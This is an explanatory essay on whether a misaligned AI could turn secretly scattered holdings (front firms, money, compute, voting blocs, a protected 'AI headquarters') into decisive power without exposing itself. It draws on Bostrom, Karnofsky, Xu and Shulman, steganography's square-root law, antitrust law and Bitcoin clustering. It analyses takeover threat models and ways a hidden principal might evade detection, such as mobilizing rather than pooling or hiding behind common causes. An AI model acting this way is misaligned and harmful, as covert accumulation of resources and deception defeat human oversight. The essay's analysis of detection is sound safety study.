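# The consolidation problem: whether scattered hidden holdings can become decisive power without exposing their owner

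## What is the consolidation problem?

The consolidation problem is an objection to scenarios in which an artificial intelligence (AI) whose goals conflict with human interests secretly gathers money, companies, computers and human helpers under many different names, and later uses them to take control of the world. According to the objection, these holdings are hard to notice but weak while they operate separately. Using them together may make them strong, but it also reveals that a single party is behind them all, and the rest of the world can then move against it. A human conspirator with many shell companies would face the same difficulty.

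### Why the takeover begins in hiding

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI takeover as the risk that sufficiently advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that people would not want it to pursue. This can happen without malice or any visible fault. Developers commonly train AI systems on human ratings, and raters reward whatever looks useful and harmless to them, so a system can learn to look good without acquiring the aims its developers intended.

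The scenarios need a misaligned system that does more than answer questions. It must be closer to what the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, calls an autonomous goal-directed entity, which sets its own goals and tries to achieve them. Bengio says these may be subgoals of goals that humans supplied. For instance, an AI told to run a profitable business might come to treat getting more computers and keeping its operators from switching it off as steps towards profit.

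The best-known account of what such an AI would do next is in philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes his scenario in four phases in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, during covert preparation, it forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes human control. Fourth, during overt implementation, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing humans at the start to remove opposition.

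A reader's notes on *Superintelligence* (2020) explain why covert preparation comes before overt implementation. The AI may hide its intentions from its programmers so that they do not shut it down, and it stops hiding once it is so capable that it no longer needs to.

In Bostrom's scenario, however, the AI improves itself before it hides, so it is already strongly superintelligent when it starts to prepare. It may be able to invent weapons that nobody else has, and might have little use for a portfolio of companies. The consolidation problem is much more serious for a less capable AI that has to win with the ordinary means of human conspirators.

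Sources disagree about how long the hidden phase would last. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital entity that does not age can plan over spans that humans hardly consider, and so could favour a restrained, covert approach. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that competition could make an AI act sooner. If several AIs are preparing, the risk that another moves first grows as each one waits, so an AI might act on a slim chance of success if it expected that chance to shrink. The two claims are compatible, since waiting is an advantage only for an AI without close rivals. Delay also adds risk for an AI that works through other people and firms, because it gives them more time to make a mistake.

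### Why it needs fronts and hired people

An AI running on somebody else's computers cannot carry a crate or sit on a company's board. To own things and get things built, it needs people and legal entities to act for it. A front entity is a firm, account or person that appears to act for itself but acts for a hidden party, called the principal, which may be a human or an AI. Dispersed holdings are money, firms, computers, votes or helpers spread over many front entities.

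People were arguing about this picture well before any AI could have attempted it. In 2012 XiXiDu, a user of the discussion site LessWrong who asked a series of researchers a standard set of questions about AI risk, interviewed Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science. Demski put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI at roughly one in a thousand. In the comments, one reader described how an AI with only an internet connection might gain power. It could earn or steal money and pose as a business, a secret society or a religious group, with a different facade for each audience. If it persuaded a few people to act in its name, it could legally start a company and buy property. A sceptic called this magic and said that running a global conspiracy would take a computer the size of the moon.

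Another commenter then described the now familiar story. A rogue AI has a large bank account, perhaps from insider trading. It hires human proxies to buy equipment and build things, and its influence grows gradually until it abruptly turns the world into paperclips (the stock example of a worthless goal pursued without limit). The commenter found this interesting as science fiction but unlikely, mainly because they thought an AI able to do all this without a single mistake was very far off. That judgement was about the AI of 2012, and it gets weaker as AI systems improve. The commenter still suggested guarding against this scenario with stricter financial transparency and auditing, which would be worth having even if no such AI ever appeared.

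A different doubt in the thread has held up better. One participant argued that money is hard to use, because building a huge company through fake identities or a straw man takes years of dealing with real people, and nobody could create a new Intel or Apple that way without the AI's creators noticing. Another disagreed, arguing that an AI that did nothing stupid could expand exponentially and undetectably, and could buy Intel within a year. A third thought the AI needed only enough helpers to build a few backup supercomputers, and that one cooperative millionaire might be enough.

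None of them had evidence, and the exchange mixes two questions that are better kept apart: whether anyone would notice the AI's holdings while they grew, and whether anyone would notice when the AI used them. The consolidation problem concerns the second question, assuming for the sake of argument that the holdings might grow unnoticed.

The fronts don't all have to be human, either. A participant in the same reading group, commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), imagined an AI making altered copies of itself that others would regard as separate entities, so that nobody could hold the original accountable for what the copies did. A firm run by such a copy would have one less employee who might talk. The difficulty is that the firm would still have to do what the principal wanted, when the principal wanted it.

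### How much power is decisive?

The AI seeks what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what is sufficient depends on the situation, since a technology that would have given its owner the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because it perhaps requires that no existing or future attack can succeed.

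In the consolidation problem, decisive power means enough power to prevail even if everyone else knows about it and resists together. This is slightly stricter than Bostrom's definition, which doesn't specify what the others know or whether they are united. A dispute in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* shows why these conditions matter. Joshua Fox offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples of decisive strategic advantage because each had defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men and no resupply. Other readers objected that disease had helped the Spanish, and that far more than a few hundred people had fought on their side. Large numbers of local rebels had joined them, mistakenly assuming that they would be well placed afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the Spanish had allies, but replied that an AI would find allies too.

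By the stricter definition, the Spanish did not have decisive power when they landed. They beat opponents who were divided and misjudged them. Anyone who raises the consolidation problem is assuming that a hidden AI's opponents would unite once they knew about it, and Kokotajlo's reply is a fair warning that this assumption could be wrong. People can disagree about whether even sole possession of a new weapon is decisive. Fox also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs, and another reader replied that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion.

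Sotala also uses a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI that destroyed civilization and itself would not have dominated the world, but it would still have caused a catastrophe. For this reason, Sotala (2019) argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the longer chapter behind the summary, that it may be unwise to focus exclusively on AIs that could dominate the world. If the argument from the consolidation problem works, it is a reason to think that dispersed holdings will not give their owner lasting control. It is a much weaker reason to think that they cannot do terrible harm, since a single front with a dangerous enough capability might do that alone.

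### The argument in five premises

Suppose one principal controls 100 firms that look unrelated. They have different directors and lines of business. Some own computers, some employ people and some only hold money. Each trades normally, and nothing an outsider would ordinarily look at connects any two of them.

The objection then runs as follows.

1. The principal keeps its holdings small and separate so that they escape notice.
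2. Used separately, the holdings are not decisive.
3. To gain decisive power, the principal must therefore use them together.
4. Joint use reveals that the holdings have one principal.
5. Once this is known, others can and will stop the principal in time.

If all five hold, the owner of the 100 firms can either stay hidden or bid for decisive power, but a bid will fail.

The first two premises already constrain the numbers. Let *s* be the most that one firm can hold without attracting attention, and *D* the amount that would be decisive. The scenario needs *s* < *D* ≤ 100*s*. (This assumes that holdings simply add up, which is not true of computers and loyal employees, but it is good enough for a rough estimate.) If each firm holds $10 million, the principal has $1 billion. Readers discussed a figure under *Superintelligence 7* that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become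 about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remarked that even then it would have only a modest fraction of world output, and that with a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the comparison too demanding, because controlling a small part of the economy is enough if it is the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. So either the 100 firms are much larger than this, or the AI gets far more out of a dollar than anyone else, or it has chosen its holdings very carefully. Otherwise, using them together would expose the principal without gaining it anything decisive.

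Premise 3 follows from premise 2, given that the principal wants decisive power. Premise 4 is about exposure, which means others learning that apparently separate entities have one principal. Identifying that principal, called attribution, is a further step. Investigators might prove that the 100 firms have a common owner without knowing that the owner is an AI. If freezing the firms' accounts were enough to stop the AI, they might not need to know.

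Premise 5 contains the most conditions. Others must be able to stop the principal, choose to do so, and succeed within the response window, which runs from the first visible joint act until resistance can no longer succeed. Without this window the argument would contradict itself, since decisive power is by definition enough to defeat everyone. The idea is that the principal does not yet have that power at the first visible joint act.

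Some of Grace's readers more or less took premise 5 for granted. When one worried about a trading AI that came to own a large share of the world's wealth, another replied, under *Superintelligence 8*, that the world would permanently close its stock markets before tolerating such dominance by a single actor. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its productive assets taken by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's. Both views are informed guesses about dominance that everyone can already see. Christiano added that a rapid jump in capabilities that took most of the world by surprise could change the outcome.

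### Three ways to bring holdings together

Consolidation means using scattered holdings together, and it can take three forms. The most literal is pooling, in which the 100 firms merge or move their money and machines into one of them. Pooling leaves by far the most evidence, because every transfer creates a record at both ends and usually another at a bank or public registry, and these records last for years.

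Under open common command, the firms keep their separate property but start taking orders from a visible headquarters. This may leave a thinner paper trail than pooling, but nobody has to infer that the firms belong together because they announce it themselves. Only whoever gives the headquarters its orders can stay hidden.

Mobilization is the use of dispersed holdings at the same time for one purpose. The holdings need not be merged, and no asset has to change hands. Outsiders can observe the timing of the actions, how they fit together, and perhaps the messages that set them off. This evidence is easier to explain away. If the 100 firms all sell the same currency on one morning, they may have a common owner, or they may all have read the same bad news. A principal could hope that people would look for a common cause, meaning an outside event that makes independent parties act alike. Premise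 4 is therefore close to a truism for open common command and very plausible for pooling, but it needs an argument for mobilization. A careful principal would presumably choose mobilization for that reason.

One of the two main replies to the argument also relies on mobilization. In this reply, the principal sets all its holdings to work at once, too fast for anyone to stop it. Its defenders can accept the first four premises and deny premise 5. Defenders of the other main reply deny premise 3, arguing that control never has to be consolidated.

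## Do scattered holdings have to act together to be decisive?

According to premises 2 and 3, the principal's separate holdings are not decisive, so it has to use them together. How far this is true depends on what the holdings are. The 100 firms might own money, votes and equipment, which behave differently when somebody tries to combine them.

Money is additive. If a principal's 100 firms each earn $1 million this year, the principal is $100 million richer, even if the firms earn it at different times and their managers don't know the other firms exist.

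Votes and shares are threshold assets, meaning their value jumps once a holder has enough of them. Going from 49% to 51% of a company's votes lets a shareholder win every ballot, even if all the other shareholders unite. Those two percentage points are worth more than the first 49, but only if all 51 go the same way.

Complementary assets are of little use without each other. Someone who needs ten parcels of land to build a factory gains little by owning nine, and a weapon is no threat without a means of delivering it.

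Premise 3 is clearly true of threshold assets. It is also true of complementary assets, although very few of the firms may need to act together. If one of 100 firms has the weapon and another can deliver it, the other 98 can carry on as before, and an investigator who connects those two has still not found the rest.

It is less clear whether additive assets such as money require joint action. The principal's firms can earn money separately, but decisive power has a threshold, so the principal can't buy it in small, separate pieces. The principal eventually has to turn the money into something else, and the firms will probably have to cooperate at that point. The exception is a goal that the principal can reach gradually, such as a slow change in public opinion, which may not require the firms to act together at all.

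### How much money could one AI command?

In the earlier example, the 100 firms had $1 billion between them. An escaped AI might raise far more by selling itself, without owning any firms. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine a company called Alpha that spends $1 trillion training Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Alice uploads a copy of itself to the internet. Alpha still has between 100 and a million times as many resources as the copy, so the copy seems to have little chance of overtaking Alpha.

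Xu and Shulman think this comparison leaves out Alice's main asset, its own weights, which are the numbers produced by training that make the model what it is. They liken Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The employee has one ten-thousandth of the fund's money, but knows its trading strategies and could sell them to a competitor.

They then estimate that a rival company, Beta, would pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for the weights. They assume that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times the training cost, that competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits, and that Beta captures 10% to 50% of the market. The lower figure follows from these assumptions, but the upper one seems to be double what they imply, since competition would reduce $3 trillion in profits to $1.5 trillion and Beta would get at most half of that, or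 $750 billion.

The true price could be much lower. Ben Pace objected in the comments that a second seller can cut profits by far more than half, because the two companies can undercut each other until prices fall to the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure how this works out in practice, and that the marginal cost of software is very low.

Even $750 billion is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. It would pay for a lot of preparation, but it isn't close to decisive power. Xu and Shulman's larger claim is that the value of the weights grows with the market for such models. If AI came to do most economic work, Alice's weights would be worth a small to moderate fraction of the world economy.

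They support this with an argument from Paul Christiano. If somebody can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile six months earlier for somebody to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform it. Investors who foresee this will invest large sums early, which makes the market huge. But the same reasoning counts against Alice, because in such a world its opponents would also have very capable models and far more money to run them.

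Growing by ordinary investment would be slow. Xu and Shulman say that the hedge fund employee would catch up with the fund in 13 years by growing twice as fast. But a commenter called Hoagy pointed out that if the fund earns 5% a year and the employee earns 10%, catching up takes nearly two centuries. Hoagy added that attracting other people's capital can be much faster, citing the asset manager BlackRock as an example. That route suits a hidden principal badly, because a fund that manages trillions for other people is conspicuous.

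Other commenters rejected the idea of counting resources. Donald Hobson argued that taking over the world might require only an insight and common laboratory equipment, and that an AI could use assets that nominally belong to someone else for its own ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had used the conquistadors to make a similar point about small forces, noted that the copy of Alice still working at Alpha could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans.

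If Hobson is right, premise 2 is false, at least for an AI as inventive as Bostrom's superintelligence, because one small holding might be decisive by itself. Kokotajlo's point is a stronger objection to the argument when the AI is weaker. A list of the principal's holdings is a poor guide to its strength if it can also weaken its opponents from inside.

### How a small bloc can win a vote

The mathematics of threshold assets is well developed and begins with the British geneticist Lionel Penrose's 1946 article *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*. Suppose that *n* people vote independently, each choosing yes or no with equal probability. If each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, the margin between the two sides averages zero and has a standard deviation of √*n*, so for large *n* it is usually small compared with *n*.

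An added bloc of *b* votes that all go the same way wins unless the other votes go against it by more than *b*. Its chance of winning is therefore about Φ(*b*/√*n*), where Φ(*x*), the normal distribution function, is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point *x* standard deviations above its average.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 other voters, so √*n* is 1,000. One firm with 20 votes wins with probability Φ(0.02), or 50.8%. If 100 such firms vote alike, they have 2,000 votes and win with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%.

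The bloc has only 0.2% of all the votes, so a small bloc can be enough. But its power comes entirely from its firms voting the same way. If each of the 100 firms voted independently, each would still win only 50.8% of the time, and the principal would gain nothing by owning them all.

Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a closely related formula to study coalitions whose members vote among themselves first and then all support whichever side won. Each member has less influence within the coalition as it grows, so the best size for its members is only about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 1,400 in an electorate of a million. A hidden principal's bloc can grow without anyone inside it losing influence, because its front entities don't need to persuade each other.

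Gelman also calculates how a coalition affects the voters outside it. In a committee of nine with no coalitions, each member has a 27.3% chance of casting the deciding vote. If three members form a coalition, their chance rises to 39.1% each, while that of the other six falls to 15.6%. The six then have good reason to form coalitions of their own. Once there are three coalitions of three, everyone's chance is 25%, lower than it was with no coalitions. Gelman conjectures that coalitions are inherently unstable for this reason.

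Outsiders can respond in this way only if they know about the bloc, but it takes few of them to remove the principal's advantage. If 2,000 of the million other voters learn how the bloc will vote and vote the opposite way, they cancel it out, and the principal is back to even odds. If 4,000 do so, the bloc's chance of winning falls from 97.7% to about 2.3%, although the other 99.6% of outsiders still vote at random. If all the outsiders unite against the bloc, it always loses. To win, the principal would need more than a million votes, which would take more than 50,000 firms with 20 votes each.

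A bloc of 100 firms may be enough to prevail unnoticed, but it does not have decisive power, which by definition has to survive discovery. The principal might still win something lasting before being discovered, such as a change to the voting rules. Penrose's result therefore leaves open whether a hidden bloc could win a few important votes and use them to become strong enough to withstand open opposition from everyone else.

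That possibility depends on close votes, and real votes are often not as close as the formula assumes. Kirsch (2006), in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, points out that Penrose's related rule for distributing votes among countries assumes that people vote independently, and examines what happens when they don't. Gelman likewise warns that random voting is a poor model for large electorates, where voters' preferences are correlated.

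If each of the million outsiders has a 51% chance of voting against the bloc instead of 50%, the outsiders vote against it by an average margin of 20,000 votes, and a bloc of 2,000 has practically no chance of winning. The principal would have to look for contests in which the public is evenly divided or hardly anyone votes.

### Control through chains of ownership

Shares are also threshold assets, and because companies can own shares in other companies, a small investment can control a lot. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, can control all three with a claim to only about 13% of the third. Buyers who quietly build up stakes in listed companies seek the same kind of leverage.

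Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, measured how far such links concentrate control over the world's large companies. They took 43,060 transnational corporations from the 2007 version of Orbis, a commercial database, and followed ownership links up to shareholders and down to subsidiaries, producing a network of about 600,000 firms and people joined by a million links.

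The database records only who owns shares, so Vitali and colleagues had to estimate who controls each company. In their main model, a shareholder with more than half of a company's shares has full control and the others have none. They then credited each shareholder with the revenue of every company it controlled, directly or through other companies.

Firms often own parts of each other in circles, so a naive calculation of how much a firm controls counts the same revenue repeatedly. In a test network of six firms worth 1 each, the naive method gave one firm a value of 55, while Vitali and colleagues' method gave it 4.7.

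They found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the corporations' total revenue. A tightly connected core of 147 corporations, most of them financial firms, held nearly 40% and had almost full control over itself. The result changed little under two other models of control, which put the number of shareholders with 80% at 763 and 648.

Vitali and colleagues' figures describe what shareholders could do with their votes. They call the core an economic "super-entity", which makes it sound like a single actor, but they acknowledge that no study has shown or ruled out that it ever acted as a bloc. They also report a dispute about whether financial institutions use their control at all. Some researchers have found large mutual funds reluctant to vote against a company's managers, while others argue that institutions get their way in private discussions.

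The list of the biggest holders is another reason for caution. The Depository Trust Company ranks 39th, although it mainly holds securities on behalf of others. Lehman Brothers ranks 34th in the 2007 data, but whatever control it had on paper did not keep it from going bankrupt in 2008.

The core therefore supports premise 3. Its members together have enormous potential control, but it remains potential unless they act together. A principal that secretly directed the 50 largest holders could in theory coordinate them, and would have almost 40% of the control in the network. But Barclays, JPMorgan Chase and the others near the top of the list are among the most closely watched firms in the world. Taking them over is a very different strategy from the one in premise 1, where the holdings escape notice because they are small.

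### Gathering at a protected site

Computers are of little use to an AI planning a takeover if people can switch them off, so it needs physical security as well as computing power. In the scenario Holden Karnofsky describes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, the AIs have to bring the two together.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could win by being numerous, even if they were no cleverer than people. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year. He assumes for the sake of argument that the copies want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, which in effect makes them a single principal.

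In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave themselves while they wait for an opportunity. Most of the servers are concentrated in a few places, which people could attack or shut down if the plan became obvious. To get around this, the AIs need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers, do research and build military equipment. Human allies would officially own it, so the authorities might find it hard to detect. Once the headquarters was strong enough to go on the offensive, AIs elsewhere would join in.

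This is literal consolidation, with mobilization to follow. Karnofsky in effect accepts premise 3, since his scattered AIs cannot win until some of them have a safe base. He also accepts part of premise 4. He expects people to see that the AIs at the headquarters are seeking autonomy and accumulating resources, but thinks the full scale of the threat could easily remain ambiguous.

His answer to the consolidation problem is that exposure might come too late to matter. The headquarters could acquire enough destructive power and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. This is well short of decisive power, since a small country cannot defeat the rest of the world. But the five-premise argument leaves out this middle position because it assumes that others can and will stop any principal that isn't yet decisive. Some principals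 might be too dangerous to stop but still too weak to win, and one that reached this stage could keep growing in full view.

A defender of the argument can reply that the headquarters must first survive a stage when it is large enough to notice but still weak enough to destroy. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could split up across many headquarters, some hidden on other people's hardware. That would limit the damage from any one discovery, but the separate sites would have to coordinate before they could win, which raises the original problem again.

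Practical limits may also keep the headquarters from growing as quickly as the number of copies suggests. Turning a robot design into a working robot takes components, factories and repeated testing. A firm that acquired a million new employees overnight would struggle to find useful work for most of them, however able they were. Copies of one model might cooperate easily because they can predict each other well, but it is less clear that they could rely on models built by rival companies. If they couldn't, the AIs would be several principals, each with a smaller share of the total.

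A government that expected AI on this scale to decide its military future would be unlikely to leave it to a private company. It would watch its rivals' projects closely and might sabotage them, which would make a secret headquarters harder to establish. It might also put its own AI in a guarded compound with an independent power supply. A misaligned AI there would have a protected site without front entities or hidden ownership for anyone to discover, because the government would openly own the site and defend it.

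## Why would joint action reveal a single principal?

A principal with no government to defend it needs its front entities to appear unconnected. According to premise 4, using them together reveals the connection. One slightly odd firm proves nothing, but 100 firms that are all slightly odd in the same way are unlikely to be a coincidence. How much this proves depends on what investigators can see and whether something else could have made the firms act alike.

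### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose an investigator measures how much electricity each firm uses for its size. Honest firms vary around an average, and the standard deviation is their typical distance from it. The principal's 100 firms are running computers for the principal, so each uses 0.3 standard deviations more than the average. About 38% of honest firms use at least that much, so none of the 100 stands out.

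Pooled detection combines weak evidence about many entities into one test. Here the investigator adds up the measurements. If each of *n* firms departs from normal by *d* standard deviations, the departures add up to *nd*. Chance variation in the total grows more slowly, with a standard deviation of only √*n*, as it did for Penrose's independent voters, so the combined signal is *nd*/√*n*, or *d*√*n*.

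With *d* = 0.3, one firm gives a signal of 0.3 and 100 firms give 3.0. A random group of 100 honest firms would score that high about once in 740 tries. The investigator still couldn't say which firms are guilty, but would have good reason to suspect the group.

### How much does spreading help?

The same formula limits how much the principal can hide. Suppose it will risk a combined signal of at most 3.0. Each of its *n* firms can depart from normal by 3/√*n*, which makes the total hidden activity 3√*n*. One firm can hide 3 units, 100 firms can hide 30, and 10,000 firms can hide 300. Using a hundred times as many firms allows only ten times as much hidden activity, because each firm must cut its own share to a tenth.

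So spreading holdings across firms helps, but much less than estimated earlier. The earlier estimate was that 100 firms could hold 100 times as much as one, giving the principal $1 billion. If a firm's visible oddness is proportional to its holdings and investigators can pool their evidence, the 100 firms can hold only ten times as much as one, giving the principal $100 million.

This limit is called the square root law, and it comes from research on steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking objects such as photographs. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker imagines a criminal who splits a secret among the many pictures on his computer. The authorities' test for hidden data gives so many false alarms that some pictures will look suspicious even if he is innocent, so they have to combine the results for the whole collection. Ker shows that, for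 a fixed risk of detection, the amount the criminal can hide grows only as the square root of the number of pictures. He and his colleagues later argued, in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, that under the right conditions the capacity of a single object should also grow as the square root of its size.

Ker checked his results on 14,000 photographs, with tens of millions of simulated tests. When the hidden data filled 1% of a collection's capacity, detection was poor with ten pictures combined. When it filled 0.1%, detection was poor even with 1,000. Above those numbers, detection improved very quickly as he added pictures. The hundredfold difference between ten and 1,000 fits the law, since hiding a tenth as much in each picture should require a hundred times as many pictures to detect.

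One of Ker's findings goes against the scenario in premise 1. In many cases the criminal does better by filling a few pictures completely and leaving the rest untouched than by putting a little in each. For example, an investigator who only counts suspicious pictures gives a very suspicious one no more weight than a mildly suspicious one. By analogy, a principal might do better with a few heavily used firms among many honest ones than with 100 slightly odd firms. But Ker points out that filling a few pictures can't work against every test, because an investigator who looked only for extreme cases would be quite likely to notice them.

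### When the square root law fails

The law assumes that the watcher sees all the data and knows what normal looks like, and the second condition is very hard to meet. Ker's test was almost unbiased on his 14,000 photographs, but on some other kinds of picture it reported on average that about 0.5% of the capacity was in use when none was. That error hardly matters for one picture, but in a large collection it causes many false alarms in the pooled test, because it looks exactly like a little hidden data in every picture. An investigator of firms would have the same problem. If their figure for normal electricity use is too low by 0.3 standard deviations, a typical group of 100 honest firms will score 3.0.

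The simple formula also understates how much honest firms resemble each other. They face the same weather and energy prices, so their electricity use rises and falls together. A correlation of only 0.05 between any two firms reduces the signal from the principal's 100 firms from 3.0 to about 1.2, and adding more firms can't raise it above about 1.3. The investigator can correct for weather and prices, but not for shared influences they don't know about.

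A few honest firms with wildly unusual figures can also dominate an average. Ker's readings had similar extremes, and by his formula a hundred times as many pictures would let the criminal hide about 17 times as much from a test based on averages, instead of ten times. With a more sophisticated test, the amount that can be hidden again grows only with the square root of the number of pictures, but the investigator must know how common the extreme cases are.

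The law also no longer holds if the imitation is perfect. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* explains that someone who could reproduce the statistics of innocent objects exactly could hide an amount of information proportional to the number of objects. Such a system will probably never exist, because nobody perfectly knows those statistics for anything as complex as digital media. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes two other exceptions, one where the watcher is uncertain what ordinary observations look like and one where the hider can write the innocent object as well as alter it. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends treating the law with caution, because different models of the problem give different answers and researchers disagree about which are realistic.

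A principal that owns a firm is partly like someone who writes the innocent object, because it can decide what the firm sells and what goes in its accounts. But it can't write the records kept by the firm's bank, suppliers and electricity company, so an investigator with access to those is closer to the situation Ker had in mind.

### Which firms should an investigator combine?

The score of 3.0 also depends on the investigator already knowing which 100 firms to add up. If those firms are scattered among 10,000 similar ones, adding up all 10,000 measurements gives a score of only 0.3, which makes the group as hard to notice as a single firm was. The score falls because the total now includes the variation among 9,900 honest firms.

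The investigator also cannot pick out the 100 oddest firms and test those. In a population of 10,000 honest firms, the 100 with the highest electricity use would have a combined score of about 27, far above the principal's 3.0, because the investigator chose them for being high. Testing every possible group of 100 would not work either, since there are more than 10²⁴¹ such groups and vast numbers of them would reach 3.0 by luck.

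The investigator needs a reason to group the firms that is unrelated to their electricity use. They might share a director, an address or a lender, or they might all have done something unusual on the same day. That last possibility is the best argument for premise 4. While the firms operate separately, nobody has a reason to compare these 100 rather than any others, but a joint act can show which firms to compare. The investigator can then search years of records that seemed unimportant at the time.

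### Coincidence and common cause

Suppose 20 independent firms each make a certain move, such as selling a particular currency, on one day in 100. The probability that all 20 do so on a given day is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. An investigator who sees this can rule out pure chance.

A common cause, such as public news, can make 20 separately owned firms far more likely to sell together. If the news raises each firm's probability of selling to 0.9, the probability that all 20 sell is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even a principal that could make all 20 sell would make the joint sale only about eight times as likely as the news does. An investigator who had put the odds of a shared principal at one in a million should therefore raise them to only about eight in a million. Joint action is strong evidence of a single principal only when nothing else explains it.

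When news prompts the sales, the investigator also has no short list of suspects. If 10,000 similar firms hear the news, about 9,000 will sell, including the principal's 20. Watching for repeated sales narrows the field slowly, because after five such days about 5,900 firms would have sold every time.

Even on a quiet day, an investigator shouldn't trust the figure of 10⁻⁴⁰, because the chance that they missed a shared cause is far higher. Perhaps a rumour went around the trade, or one bank gave all 20 firms the same advice. How much a joint act reveals depends mostly on how thoroughly someone can rule out such explanations.

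Still, hiding behind a common cause would limit what the principal could do. It would have to wait for news that gives its firms a reason to do what it wants, and that news may never come. Its firms would also have less effect, because thousands of others would be acting at the same time and might want the opposite result. And news tends to make firms do the same thing, whereas a bid for power may need them to do different things that fit together. A bad inflation report might explain why 20 firms sold a currency, but not why one bought a warehouse, another filled it with computers, and a third hired guards for it, all in the same week. For those actions, each firm would need its own plausible business reason.

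### How US courts treat parallel conduct

Antitrust courts have dealt with this problem for decades, because companies that secretly agree on prices behave much like companies that respond separately to the same market. The leading American case on what a plaintiff must allege is the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*. Customers accused regional telephone companies of conspiring to keep newcomers out and agreeing not to enter each other's territory. The companies had held local monopolies until the Telecommunications Act of 1996 obliged them to share their networks with competitors.

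The companies had behaved alike, but the trial court dismissed the complaint because each company's conduct was consistent with its own economic interest, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. A company that doesn't want to help new competitors can obstruct them without conspiring with anyone. The appeals court revived the case, but the Supreme Court sided with the trial court by seven votes to two. According to Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson*, the justices held that a plaintiff who alleges parallel conduct and asserts a conspiracy must also describe a context that suggests an earlier agreement.

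Lawyers call the missing evidence a "plus factor". The Federalist Society's summary of the case describes this as evidence that the defendants' behaviour would have been against their own interests unless they had an agreement. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that even before *Twombly*, defendants could win without a trial if no plus factor tended to rule out the possibility that each had decided alone. In statistical terms, plaintiffs have to find conduct that a common cause doesn't explain well.

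A later case against three makers of DRAM, a type of computer memory, shows how hard this can be. The law firm Severson & Werson reports that the makers slowed the growth of their output when memory was oversupplied and prices were falling. Samsung did so first, and its two smaller competitors followed a month later. The plaintiffs alleged eight plus factors, but the court thought only one pointed towards conspiracy, and only slightly. The smaller companies could have watched Samsung and copied it.

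Antitrust law looks for agreements between separate companies, so it is only a rough guide to finding one hidden owner. It also protects defendants from expensive lawsuits, which a security agency may care about much less. But the rule matters for premise 4 because the emails and contracts that would prove an agreement are usually inside the companies, and a plaintiff whose complaint fails at this early stage never gets to demand them. Someone who sees only parallel behaviour may be right about the cause and still have no legal means of confirming it. The difficulty grows when no agreement exists, as can happen when pricing algorithms come to behave alike.

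### How Bitcoin payments link addresses

Pooling leaves evidence, and the digital currency Bitcoin is a well-measured example. Anyone can read the record of every Bitcoin payment, but it lists addresses instead of names. One person can create thousands of addresses, and the addresses themselves don't show that they share an owner.

Bitcoin provides a small-scale example of the consolidation problem. If someone has one coin at each of five addresses and wants to make a payment of five coins, the payment has to draw on all five addresses and include a valid signature for each. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, Satoshi Nakamoto pointed out that such a payment shows the addresses had the same owner. Anyone who learns who owns one of the addresses may then be able to use the others to identify more of that owner's payments.

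Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues applied this rule to the whole payment record in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), and it sorted about 12 million addresses into more than five million groups. To name the groups, they opened accounts with Bitcoin businesses and bought things from them, noting which addresses the businesses used. One identified address was enough to name a whole group. They also tried a second rule that guesses which address receives the payer's change. An early version merged Mt. Gox, then the largest Bitcoin exchange, and Silk Road, a drug market, into one apparent owner, so they made the rule stricter.

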